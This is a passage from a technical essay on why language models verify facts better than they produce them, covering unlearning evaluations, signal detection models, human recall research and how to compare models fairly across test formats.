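On the questions used for unlearning, the model made more errors when they were true-or-false than when they were multiple choice or fill-in-the-blank. The same was true in five of the six combinations of method and question set. The exception was SimNPO+RT on set 2, where the error rate was 11.9% for true-or-false questions and 23.6% for fill-in-the-blank questions.

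But the true-or-false losses did not extend to the other set, where every method had an error rate between 0% and 4%. Across all formats, the model trained to forget set 1 was wrong on about 11% of set 2, almost the same as before unlearning. Paul and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppressed answers to particular questions without removing the claims behind them.

The 67.3% error rate is also evidence against lost knowledge. A model that had forgotten the claims and was guessing would be wrong about half the time. This one was wrong significantly more often, so it was systematically giving the opposite answer.

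One possible reason is that set 1 contains the true statements and set 2 the false ones. Training a model to forget set 1 would then teach it to answer "False", which would always be the right answer in set 2. The paper's examples suggest this split because each printed pair of true-or-false questions has one true statement and one false one, and all three true-or-false examples of successful forgetting are true statements.

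If so, the model trained on set 1 has a hit rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. With the usual adjustment for a rate of zero, its d' is about 2.1 and its criterion about 1.5. The model trained on set 2 has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, which gives a d' of about 2.2 and a criterion of about −1.1. Unlearning would have moved the two models' thresholds in opposite directions while leaving them equally able to separate true statements from false ones. Putting both true and false statements in each set would test this.

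The fill-in-the-blank questions print two possible answers beside the blank, so they test recognition rather than production, and the table therefore compares several kinds of recognition. In a separate test with 50 open questions, the researchers measured the average negative log-likelihood of the right answers, which is higher when the model gives those answers lower probability. It rose from 1.39 to 2.59, so unlearning affected production too, but this figure cannot be compared with an error rate.

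### Unlearning scores that disagree

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared multiple-choice and open answers more directly. They used twelve methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An entailment model checked whether each open reply supported the reference answer. Before the removal, 70% of the model's replies did. The table shows two of the methods: NPO, which penalises the model for producing the target text, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal states when it processes that text.

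| Method | Multiple choice, target knowledge | Open replies that support the reference answer | Multiple choice, general knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% |
| RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% |

Both methods look equally successful on multiple choice, where guessing scores 25%. But the RMU model still gave a supporting reply to 16% of the open questions, while its multiple-choice score, corrected for guessing, implies that it could identify the right answer to less than 3% of the questions. This is the clearest case here of a model producing more answers than it can recognize. The open score was 12% when GPT-4o mini judged the replies instead, so the result does not depend on one entailment model, though both judges may have accepted some vague replies.

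The NPO model's open score is misleading in the other direction. In one published example, the model repeated a meaningless string. It also did much worse than the RMU model on open tests of mathematics and following instructions. Its 2% score partly reflects damage to its ability to write, so the score cannot show how much of the target knowledge remains.

The scoring rule can change the result even when the questions stay the same. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearned models that had since received further training. They scored multiple choice both by the most probable option letter and by the option text with the highest average probability per token. The models' accuracy returned to that of the original model under the letter rule but remained lower under the text rule, particularly for models unlearned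 with NPO.

In another comparison, Feng and colleagues used prompts designed to bring out the removed knowledge. An unlearned model showed the usual advantage for recognition, scoring 53.9% when it chose an answer by letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, but the letter score is still about 39% after correcting for it.

They also gave the original Zephyr-7B and two unlearned versions a memorisation test, which counts how often a short enough prompt leads to the right answer. The results depended on what counted as giving that answer:

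| What the model had to do | RMU version | NPO version |
|---|---|---|
| Give the right letter a higher probability than the other three | Slightly below the original | Slightly below the original |
| Make the right letter its most likely next token | Far below the original | Far below the original |
| Write the right answer | Below the original on two of three subjects | Tended to exceed the original |

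An evaluator could conclude from these results that NPO barely worked, worked well or made matters worse. The first two tasks differ only in whether the right letter competes with just the other three letters or with every possible reply. A model can keep ranking the four letters in the same order while becoming less likely to reply with a letter at all, which would lower its score only on the second task. The test used a different length limit for each task, so its success rates can be compared between models on the same task but not between tasks.

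### When the usual direction fails

Verification tends to show no more than generation when a model has never learned a fact, or has learned it well enough to pass both tests. Having the model judge its own answers can also reveal nothing more, either because the answers hardly vary or because the model rates its wrong answers as highly as its right ones.

A model can do better at generation than verification when the open task accepts many answers but the multiple-choice test accepts only one, especially if the wrong options differ from it in small details. The same can happen when a yes-or-no question depends on a fact it doesn't state and the model must answer immediately. Unlearning can reverse the usual advantage of verification by changing how a model uses "True", "False" or the option letters, even if much of the knowledge remains.

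None of these conditions is typical of a test that states a single fact plainly and asks an ordinary model whether it is true. Even in such a test, a model sometimes rejects a fact it produced itself. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave "fruit" as its own answer for olives but denied that olives are fruit. An average score can hide such cases, because a model may accept many more facts than it can produce and still reject some of those it produces.

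## Why a supplied answer makes knowledge easier to show

A finished Sudoku takes less work to check than to solve, but checking a fact requires knowledge that the claim itself doesn't contain. To judge "Paris is the capital of France" correctly, a model has to draw on its training, just as it does when it names the city itself. Davidson and colleagues therefore separate gaps between judging and producing answers on facts from those on computational problems, and from gaps of taste, in which a model prefers better writing than it can produce.

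Guessing accounts for much of the gap on facts, but in some experiments part of the gap remained after allowing for it. This remainder has four likely explanations. First, the right answer competes with fewer alternatives when the model is given a claim or a short list of options than when it is asked an open question. Second, partial knowledge, such as the right country or period, is enough to reject many wrong answers. Third, the words of the answer may help the model retrieve the fact. Fourth, a model must give high probability to one exact piece of text to produce an answer, but to rank answers it only has to put them in the right order. All four could affect the same test, and different experiments support different ones.

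### Fewer rivals

Signal detection theory predicts how much the number of rivals should matter. Each candidate answer has some amount of apparent truth, as single claims did earlier. Measured in standard deviations, it averages 0 for wrong answers and d' for the right one, and the model picks the candidate with the most. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, give the chance that it picks the right one out of M candidates:

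P = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(M − 1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. If the right answer has apparent truth x, then Φ(x) is the chance that a given wrong answer has less. Raising Φ(x) to the power M − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong answers have less. The integral averages this chance over all values of x, weighted by how often the right answer has that apparent truth.

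If d' is 2 and the right answer scores exactly its average, 2, it beats a single wrong answer 98% of the time. It beats all of nine wrong answers 81% of the time, all of 29 51% of the time, and all of 99 only 10% of the time. Averaging over all values of x gives the second row of the table. The true-or-false column assumes a threshold halfway between the two averages, which gives a score of Φ(d'/2).

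| d' | True or false | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 30 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 34% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 67% | 49% | 32% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 90% | 81% | 68% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

The figures for 30 and 100 candidates use an approximation from Green and Dai (1991), *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, which also shows why the scores fall. The right answer must outscore every wrong one to be chosen. With 100 candidates, the best of the 99 wrong answers scores about 2.5 on average, above the right answer's average of 2.

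A model could score 84% on true-or-false claims and 32% on open questions with a hundred plausible answers while using the same stored evidence for both. Correcting for guessing still leaves 68% against 32%. That correction assumes that a model either knows a fact or guesses blindly, but in this example the model has some evidence about every fact, and the evidence is sometimes misleading.

Moving down the table, d' rises, as it would while a model learns. After the correction for guessing, the gap between true-or-false claims and a hundred candidates is 31 points at a d' of 1, 37 points at 2, 19 points at 3 and 4 points at 4. Davidson and colleagues saw much the same pattern with invented facts, where verification came first and production caught up later. Forgetting would lower d' again. If it fell from 4 to 2, the uncorrected true-or-false score would fall from 98% to 84% and the hundred-candidate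 score from 92% to 32%. The same stored evidence could therefore support both abilities, even though one declines much earlier than the other.

Real scores are a weak test of the formula because nobody knows how many candidate scores were plausible under the model. GPT 5.4's verdicts on basketball scores from 2013 give a d' of about 2.0, and it could produce 50% of the scores. The formula predicts that percentage if there were about thirty candidates, but assuming a different number would have let it fit almost any other result.

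The calculation is also idealised, because it assumes that the candidates' scores are independent and equally variable, and that all wrong answers are equally plausible. One strong false association, such as BMW for the Volvo B58, can cause more errors than a hundred implausible candidates. If a familiar question raises every candidate's score, it will distort true-or-false verdicts but not choices between candidates, because a shared increase doesn't change their ranking.

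The calculation also uses the same d' for every fact, whereas in a real test d' always varies between facts. A model with a d' of 4 for half the facts and 0 for the rest will score 74% on true-or-false claims and pick the right answer from a hundred candidates 46% of the time. A model with a d' of 1.3 for every fact will also score 74% on the claims, but only 13% with a hundred candidates. An evaluator therefore cannot predict a production score from a verification score without knowing how evenly the model's knowledge is spread across the facts.

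Having fewer competing answers cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*. The paper's measure, K, compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time, so adding candidates does not make the task harder. Models still ranked answers better when judging them than when producing them. The formula does help explain why the paper's classifier ranked pairs well but often put a wrong answer first. A scoring method with a d' of 2 has a K of about 0.92, but it ranks a single right answer first among 256 candidates only 22% of the time.

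### Knowing part of the answer

A model may know that a painter was born in France without knowing in which city. Suppose that it considers 100 cities, ten of them French, and has no preference among the ten. It will name the right city 10% of the time. If it accepts any French city and rejects the rest, its true-or-false score depends on where the evaluator finds the false claims:

| False claims name | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
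|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 99 wrong cities | 100% | 9% | 95% |
| Only the nine wrong French cities | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The first test would suggest that the model knows almost every birthplace, and the second that it knows none. Correcting the 95% for guessing does not help, because the model knows something true that is enough to reject most of the false claims.

Davidson and colleagues make the same point by noting that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than it can reject "London". Their Billboard song chart results fit this explanation well. A model that has learned roughly when a song was popular, but not the exact week, will reject a random song more easily than one from a neighbouring week, as both models did. Each claim named a single song, so the number of rivals was the same in both cases.

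Open questions usually give no credit for partial knowledge. If a model answers "France" when asked for the city, a strict grader will mark it wrong, even though the country is correct. On a true-or-false test, the same model gets credit, and the score doesn't reveal that it knew only the country. An evaluator checking for gross mistakes may be content with a model that can rule out the wrong country, but it would be misleading to report that the model knows the city.

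### What people recall but fail to recognise

Psychologists have found that people usually score higher on recognition tests than on recall tests. One traditional explanation is that recall requires a person to search memory for candidates and then recognise the right one, whereas a recognition test supplies the candidate, so no search is needed. This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that people can recognise everything they can recall, and sometimes they cannot.

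People can fail to recognise a word that they can recall. Tulving, in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had recalled the second word of every pair twice without error. When he showed them the second words alone, they failed to identify about 10%. In 1973 Tulving and Donald Thomson described more such cases. In a typical experiment, a person studies the pair "glue" and "chair", later fails to recognise "chair" as a word from the list, and then recalls it when given "glue".

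Tulving and Thomson proposed that what people store with a memory determines which cues will bring it back, a principle they called encoding specificity. According to the review *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*, a cue works only to the extent that its information is also in the stored memory. The word "chair" may be a poor cue for a memory of seeing "chair" next to "glue", even though it is the word the person is trying to remember.

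Those experiments tested memory for a recent list, but the same thing happens with general knowledge. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people which surnames belonged to famous people and then gave them cues to recall the same surnames. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled.

Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, found that the results depended on the kind of surname. Twenty-four students read 96 surnames and circled the famous ones. They then filled in surnames from a description and a first name, such as "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*, James Fenimore ____". Half of the 48 famous surnames were common, like Cooper, and half were very rare, like Kierkegaard.

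| | Common surnames | Rare surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Famous names recognised | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Other names wrongly circled | 14.9% | 5.4% |
| Recalled names that the students had not recognised | 35% | 1.4% |

Caution in circling names does not explain the difference. The first two rows imply a criterion of about 0.6 for common surnames and 0.8 for rare surnames, so the students were, if anything, more reluctant to circle rare ones. They were also better at telling famous names from the others when the surnames were rare, with a d' of about 1.5, against 0.9 for common surnames.

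Muter favours a modified two-stage theory in which memory holds a separate entry for each Cooper a person has heard of. The surname alone may retrieve the wrong Cooper, while the description leads to the novelist. A rare surname such as Kierkegaard has only one entry to retrieve. Encoding specificity could also fit the result, but Muter objects that it does not explain why rare names differ from common ones.

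These experiments show that recognition is not just recall with the search removed, and that people usually do better on whichever test gives them the better cue. But they give little reason to expect a language model to do worse at verification. In Muter's recognition test, people saw only "Cooper", without the description they later received for recall. A claim such as "James Fenimore Cooper wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*" includes everything in the question as well as the answer. A missing cue therefore doesn't explain why Gemma-2-2B named "fruit" for olives and then rejected the claim that olives are fruit.

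### The answer as a cue

Calderon and colleagues draw two parallels with human memory. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, people are sure they know a word but cannot produce it, and often find it by thinking of related things. In the feeling of knowing, people predict that they will recognise an answer they cannot recall. The researchers suggest that a gap between storing and recalling information may arise in any system that has to retrieve it under different conditions from those in which it was learned, though they do not claim that language models use the same processes as people.

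Their own results give some support to this. When prompted with the original Wikipedia passage, models completed facts that they could not produce from a plain question, so a cue can help without showing the model the answer. But a passage also rules out some rival answers, and the passage tasks had a more lenient passing rule.

Lin and colleagues' experiment with invented people provides better evidence. When the description had come before the name in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could usually produce the name but did little better than chance at choosing it from four options. Having fewer possible answers should never lower a score if the model is using the same information, so the options must have changed how it tried to retrieve the fact.

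Results for the opposite order are also evidence against the rivals explanation. When the name had come first in training, the model chose the right name from four options 78% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.8. At that d', it should pick the right name from 1,000 candidates about 9% of the time. It scored under 3% on the open question, even though a correct name would have earned full marks. Either the model had thousands of plausible names to choose from or, more likely, seeing the name gave it access to evidence that the description did not.

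Cues may also explain why models accepted both the old and new versions of an invented fact. Supplying either version as the answer could help the model recall the training sentences that contained it, whereas a question without a supplied answer would prompt whichever version was easier to recall, usually the newer one. If so, a supplied answer can prompt recall of an outdated fact as easily as a current one.

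Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the hidden knowledge *Inside-Out* found in models' internal states may consist of facts the models could state in the right context, rather than facts only a classifier can reach. Nobody has yet checked whether the original passages would enable the models in *Inside-Out* to produce the correct answers that the classifier ranked first but they never wrote.

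### One exact piece of text

A language model produces an answer one token at a time and can go wrong at each step. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, a random sample will get a one-token name right 80% of the time but a five-token name only 33% of the time. A verdict on a supplied answer is usually a single word or letter. Davidson and colleagues list this difference in length among the plausible reasons for the factual gap.

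Always taking the most likely token does not solve the problem. Suppose that the right answer to a question is Boston, and a model gives the possible answers these probabilities:

| Answer | First word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.35 |
| New York | New | 0.25 |
| New Orleans | New | 0.20 |
| New Haven | New | 0.20 |

Boston, the correct answer, is the most likely of the four complete answers, so an evaluator who compared their probabilities would mark the model correct. But the probability of starting with "New" is 0.65, so if the model takes the most likely word at each step, it will write "New York".

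Wording creates a similar problem, because a model may divide its probability between "Volvo", "Volvo Buses" and "the Volvo bus company", so that each ranks below a wrong answer with only one common form. A model may also rate an answer as very likely to be true but seldom produce it because another answer ranks first, as with oganesson and helium. Rodriguez and colleagues corrected for this and improved Gemma-2-9B's production scores without any training, so some of the apparent weakness in production was a preference for common answers, which has little to do with whether the model rates the others as true.

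Differences in wording cannot explain the gap on Davidson and colleagues' invented facts, because "Hoibalbali" has no synonyms. But the model has to spell out this unfamiliar name from several tokens, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. A model might have learned the name fairly well and still fail to write it.

### The "Is it valid?" theorem

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a relation between producing errors and failing to detect them. The proof concerns a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and assumes that the training data contain no errors. Each prompt c has a set of valid replies, V_c, which includes "I don't know", and a set of plausible but wrong replies, E_c.

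They then turn the model into a classifier that answers "Is it valid?" The classifier accepts a reply if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/N, where N is the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt. The test for this classifier takes half of its replies from the training distribution and half at random from the wrong replies. If err is the model's chance of producing an error and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate, the theorem is

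err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The first correction is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. It is small when there are many possible wrong replies. For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of its test, the model's error rate must be at least 39% minus δ.

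The second correction, δ, measures calibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own replies have a probability above 1/N and how often replies in the training data do. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities on one side of the threshold up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but have a large δ.

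The proof treats replies above and below the threshold separately.

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are wrong replies that it accepts. For a given prompt, each one makes up at most 1/(2N) of the classifier's test, because wrong replies share half of the test and there are at least N of them. But the model produces each one with a probability above 1/N. Its production errors above the threshold are therefore at least twice the classifier's errors there.

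2. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid replies that it rejects. Twice their share of the test equals the share of the training distribution below the threshold, since valid replies make up half of the test. The model's own replies fall below the threshold equally often, to within δ. At most max|V_c|/N of those replies can be valid, because each has a probability of at most 1/N. The rest must be errors.

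Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Guessing alone should make the error rate about twice as high when a model produces answers as when it classifies them. A model that knows nothing and gives all 365 dates the same probability produces a wrong date 99.7% of the time, while its classifier is wrong half the time. The same ratio holds for a model that knows some facts and guesses on the rest, because a guess is right half the time on the classifier's test and almost never on an open question.

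Kalai and colleagues show that on multiple-choice questions with one right answer among C options, a model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that any model of the same kind could achieve as a classifier, at any threshold. The factor is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four and 1.8 for ten, the same ratios that guessing produces. Their main theorem gives no useful bound for true-or-false questions because, with only one wrong reply, the first correction term is at least 1, which cancels the rest of the right-hand side.

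The theorem's classifier uses the probabilities with which the model produces replies, not the model's response to a question about them, so the theorem does not show that a model will do better when asked to verify an answer. For example, a model could know every birthday but say "True" to any claim. It would be wrong on half of a balanced test, and putting that error rate into the theorem would suggest that it gets nearly every birthday wrong. The theorem's classifier would still accept the right dates and reject the others, so this example does not contradict the theorem.

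*Inside-Out* found that production probabilities and "True" scores ranked the same answers differently, so the distinction matters in practice. The theorem relates production errors only to production probabilities. It also sets a minimum for those errors but no maximum, so it cannot predict the size of a gap. It applies best to base models, and most of the models in these experiments have had further training that can disturb their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

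### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An evaluator could test the same facts with two, four, ten, thirty and a hundred options, always including the right answer and drawing the wrong ones at random from a single pool. If only the number of wrong options matters, one distribution of d' across the facts should predict all the scores, including the true-or-false score. The two-option score is especially informative because it can distinguish between models with the same true-or-false score. A model that scores 84% on true-or-false claims should score about 92% with two options if it has a d' of 2 for every fact, but still 84% if it knows some facts perfectly and guesses on the others.

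To remove the advantage of having fewer competing answers, the list could contain the right answer and every answer the model gives in a thousand attempts at the open question. If the model still chose the right answer much more often than it produced that answer in the open attempts, the words on the list must have helped, either as cues or by sparing the model from having to write the answer out. Very long lists cause other problems, such as a preference for options near the beginning, so the order would have to vary.

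Training a model on invented facts could show whether a supplied answer helps because it acts as a cue or because the model no longer has to produce the exact text. Researchers could independently vary the answer's length in tokens and whether it comes before or after the subject in the training sentences. If producing exact text is the obstacle, the gap between the two test formats should grow with the answer's length. If the answer acts as a cue, the gap should be widest when the answer came first in training, because seeing it lets the model recall the rest of the sentence in its original order.

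Testing for partial knowledge requires a different choice of false answers. Researchers could invent people, their birth towns, and the regions containing those towns, then write false claims that name either another town in the correct region or a town in a different region. A model that knows the birth town should reject both kinds of claim equally often. A model that knows only the region will reject towns in other regions but accept those in the correct one, and a separate question about the region would confirm that it knows the region.

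## How to compare models fairly across formats

The ranking of two models can reverse when the test format changes, even if what they know stays the same. One model may be worse at following the instructions, more likely to call a statement true, or more likely to guess. To compare what the models know, an evaluator has to keep these differences out of the scores, or at least measure them.

### Task demands

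Psychologists who test young children face a similar problem. A child may know a word but fail a test of it because the question is confusing or the word is hard to say. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands, and they affect younger children more than older ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands also affect weaker models more than stronger ones. They compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one on four tasks, using 13 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

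| Task | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of several possible answers |
| Find the price of a coat, if a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13 | Write the answer ($1.50) | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one ($3) |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word is likely to come next | Read off the word's probability as the next word of the passage |
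| Find the grammatical sentence in a pair | Answer a question about which sentence is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The more demanding method usually gave lower scores, and the drop was larger for smaller models on every task except the trick questions about prices, where the trend was not significant. The Pythia models mostly did not follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on the first and third tasks at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding method.

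Guessing could produce part of this result. Hu and Frank measured the loss as a difference in log-odds. If a model solves a share k of the problems and guesses between two options on the rest, having the options raises its log-odds by ln(1 + 1/k), which is 2.4 for a model that solves 10% of the problems and 1.1 for one that solves 50%. The weaker model then seems to lose more from having to write the answer, even though neither model has any trouble writing it. With more options, both figures would be smaller, but the weaker model's would still be larger. The last two tasks are better evidence, because chance is 50% under both methods for the sentence pairs and word prediction has no options to guess from.

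None of the four tasks tests knowledge of facts, and the models are now old. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a related problem when testing newer models on facts. Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and versions of them post-trained to act as assistants, whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also answered perfectly, but those of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered poorly until post-training improved their answers. Someone who saw only the base models' answers might have concluded that some of them knew much less geography than others.

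### Leanings towards one answer

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for the same habit with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. For example, Braun asked neutrally whether a contract clause was valid or void, and in other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun reports that the models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, though the pattern was clear only in English.

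The English counts suggest a different interpretation. All three columns below record the same verdict, so a consistent model would have the same number in each.

| Model | Chose the first option ("valid") | Said "yes" to "Is it valid?" | Said "no" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
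| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 43% |

The last column is lower than the first for all five models, whereas a preference for the word "no" should make it higher. Braun finds a rise in "no" for four of them by comparing these answers with how often each model chose the *second* option in the neutral version, even though "no" now stands for the first. The models seem more inclined to reject whatever the question proposes. Some of the drop could also come from the neutral version, where "valid" always came first and may have been chosen more often because of its position. Llama-3.1-8B said "yes" 2,003 times to the plain question and 2,004 times to the one with "disagree", so the word may have had no effect on its answers.

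Other models lean towards accepting statements, as GPT 5.4 Mini did when it reasoned for longer. An evaluator therefore cannot apply the same correction to every model.

An evaluator also cannot remove the leaning by adjusting the temperature. Cacioli tested whether temperature would move a model's criterion without changing its sensitivity, and found in 168,000 trials measuring models' confidence in their own answers that it changed both. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the criterion rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4, and the AUC of the confidence scores rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The higher AUC did not mean better knowledge, since the base Llama model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59.2% to 33.6% over the same range. Accuracy fell because a higher temperature also changes which answers a model writes.

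The prompt can matter as much as the model. In the main experiment in *Represented but misread*, the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Swapping the order of the two answers moved the criterion by an average of 0.78 but sensitivity by only 0.16. The base OLMo 2 model leaned towards "AI" for 89% of the short chat messages with one order and for none with the other. Laubrock concludes that a criterion is a property of a model and a prompt together.

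An evaluator might try to make the comparison fair by telling every model that half of the claims are true. Laubrock's results suggest that this would affect each model differently. An ideal judge would raise its log-odds for "AI" by 2.77 when the prompt said that 80% of the texts were AI-written instead of 20%. The base models raised theirs by 6–51% of that amount, and five of the six post-trained models raised theirs by 130–390% of it.

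A model's criterion on one test may also not predict its criterion on another. Dong and colleagues found no correlation (−0.01) between models' criteria on a test the researchers built of when to act and on a benchmark of when to call a software tool. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, leaned in opposite directions on the test of when to act, so the criterion needs to be measured again for each new release.

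### A lead that disappears when false claims are added

An invented example shows how much a leaning can distort a comparison:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions answered correctly | 40% | 45% |
| True claims accepted | 90% | 75% |
| False claims accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 82.5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.5 | 0.3 |

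A leads by 15 points on true claims alone, so an evaluator who tested only those might report that B is better at producing facts but A is better at recognising them. When false claims are included, B leads in both formats. A's high hit rate comes partly from its tendency to answer "true". If both models had a neutral criterion, A's balanced accuracy would be about 78% and B's about 84%.

On ordinary accuracy, the two models tie when two-thirds of the claims are true, and A leads when the share is any higher.

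The generation-verification gap is just as sensitive to the choice of score. A has the larger gap when the score is the share of true claims accepted (50 points, against 30 for B), but the smaller gap when the score is balanced accuracy (35 points, against 37.5). A's gap is also smaller after a correction for guessing, which for balanced true-or-false claims means subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. The corrected claim scores are 50% for A and 65% for B, and the gaps shrink to 10 and 20 points.

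### Writing the test items

A fair comparison starts with the same facts in every format. If the evaluator drops a fact from the open test because its question has several right answers, they have to drop it from the other tests too. Otherwise the scores cover different facts, and a difference in subject matter can look like an effect of format.

Every true claim needs a false counterpart so that the evaluator can measure the false-alarm rate. The evaluator can write the counterpart by replacing the answer with a wrong one and keeping the rest of the sentence. Adding "not" is riskier because some models fail on the negation even if they know the fact, as the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus did.

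The wrong answer should be of the same type as the right one, such as a city for a city or a year for a year. One way to do this is to swap answers between facts. "Nairobi is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Kenya" contain the same names as the two true claims, so a model can't tell which claims are true from the names alone.

A wrong answer of the right type can still be easy to reject. Cacioli matched distractors to the right answers by subject and length and filtered them by similarity of meaning. Two of the three models still chose the right answer from four options on 97.5% and 94.5% of the trivia questions, which left little room to measure differences between them. It is better to write two sets of false claims, one with distant answers and one with close ones, such as a neighbouring town or the previous year, and to score the sets separately. A model with partial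 knowledge may reject the distant answers but accept the close ones.

All the models should be tested on the same wrong answers. If each had to reject its own earlier mistakes, each would be taking a different test. Using only one model's mistakes would put that model at a disadvantage, because it is the most likely to accept them. A pool with equal numbers of mistakes from each model avoids both problems.

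### Running the models

A comparison between models can change with the wording of the prompt. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of texts, for 18 comparisons in total, and repeated them with two other prompts. Post-training lowered sensitivity on average, but only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three prompts. Evaluators should average over several wordings and both orders of the answers, and report how much the results vary. Using each model's best wording is also defensible if the evaluator chooses it using facts that are not in the test.

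Evaluators should word some questions to ask whether the claim is *false*. Dong and colleagues used such reversed questions to separate real caution from a preference for the word "No". Suppose a model's criterion is 0.9 when the question is "Is this true?" and −0.3 when it is "Is this false?", counting "No" to the second question as accepting the claim. The average, 0.3, is the model's reluctance to accept claims. Half the difference, 0.6, is its preference for "No", which makes it look more cautious on the first question and less on the second. In four of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way, nearly all the apparent caution was a preference for "No".

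Thinking budgets should also be equal, but the companies' own settings do not equalize them. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at the "max" setting, GPT-6 Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task on a broad set of benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.1 used about 78,000. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports about 62,000 for that model at its highest setting, "high". The evaluator should set one token limit for every model in both formats and publish how many tokens each model used. Where models allow it, a run without thinking shows how much any difference depends on thinking.

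It also helps to check that a model gives verdicts at all. Laubrock excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the two permitted answers together received less than 30% of a model's probability. Below that level, a poor score may mean only that the model was likely to write something else.

### Refusals and guesses

A model that declines to answer when unsure will usually score lower on open questions than one that knows the same facts and guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, when introducing its AA-Omniscience test of factual recall, that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than an admission of ignorance.

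The test measures a model's willingness to guess by what the company calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon (both in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

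Such a difference in guessing rates can make one model score higher than another that knows just as many of the facts. If two models each know half of the facts on a test, but one guesses at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and the other at Gemini 4 Argon's, they score about 53% and 50% when one guess in ten is right. When three guesses in ten are right, they score about 60% and 51%.

The ranking on AA-Omniscience changes with the scoring. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it has a lower net score (46 against 54). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies that Fable was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%, and it declined or only partly answered the other 37% or so. If it had attempted all of those and got a quarter right, it would have matched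 Fable's accuracy. The published figures therefore don't show which model knows more.

Guessing and knowledge can also change separately from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was no lower.

Net scores solve this problem within the open format but create another when an evaluator compares formats. On balanced true-or-false claims, a blind guess is right half the time, so guesses add nothing to the net score on average. On open questions, nearly every blind guess is wrong and loses a point. A model that knows half the facts and guesses on the rest would have a net score of about 0 on open questions and 50 on claims, a 50-point gap caused only by the scoring rule. If it declined instead of guessing, it would score 50 on both.

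Evaluators can compare models more fairly if they report the shares of right, wrong, partial and declined answers separately, and allow "I don't know" in both formats or neither. They can then ask the declined questions again and require a best guess. If a model gets many of them right, it knew answers that it had declined to give.

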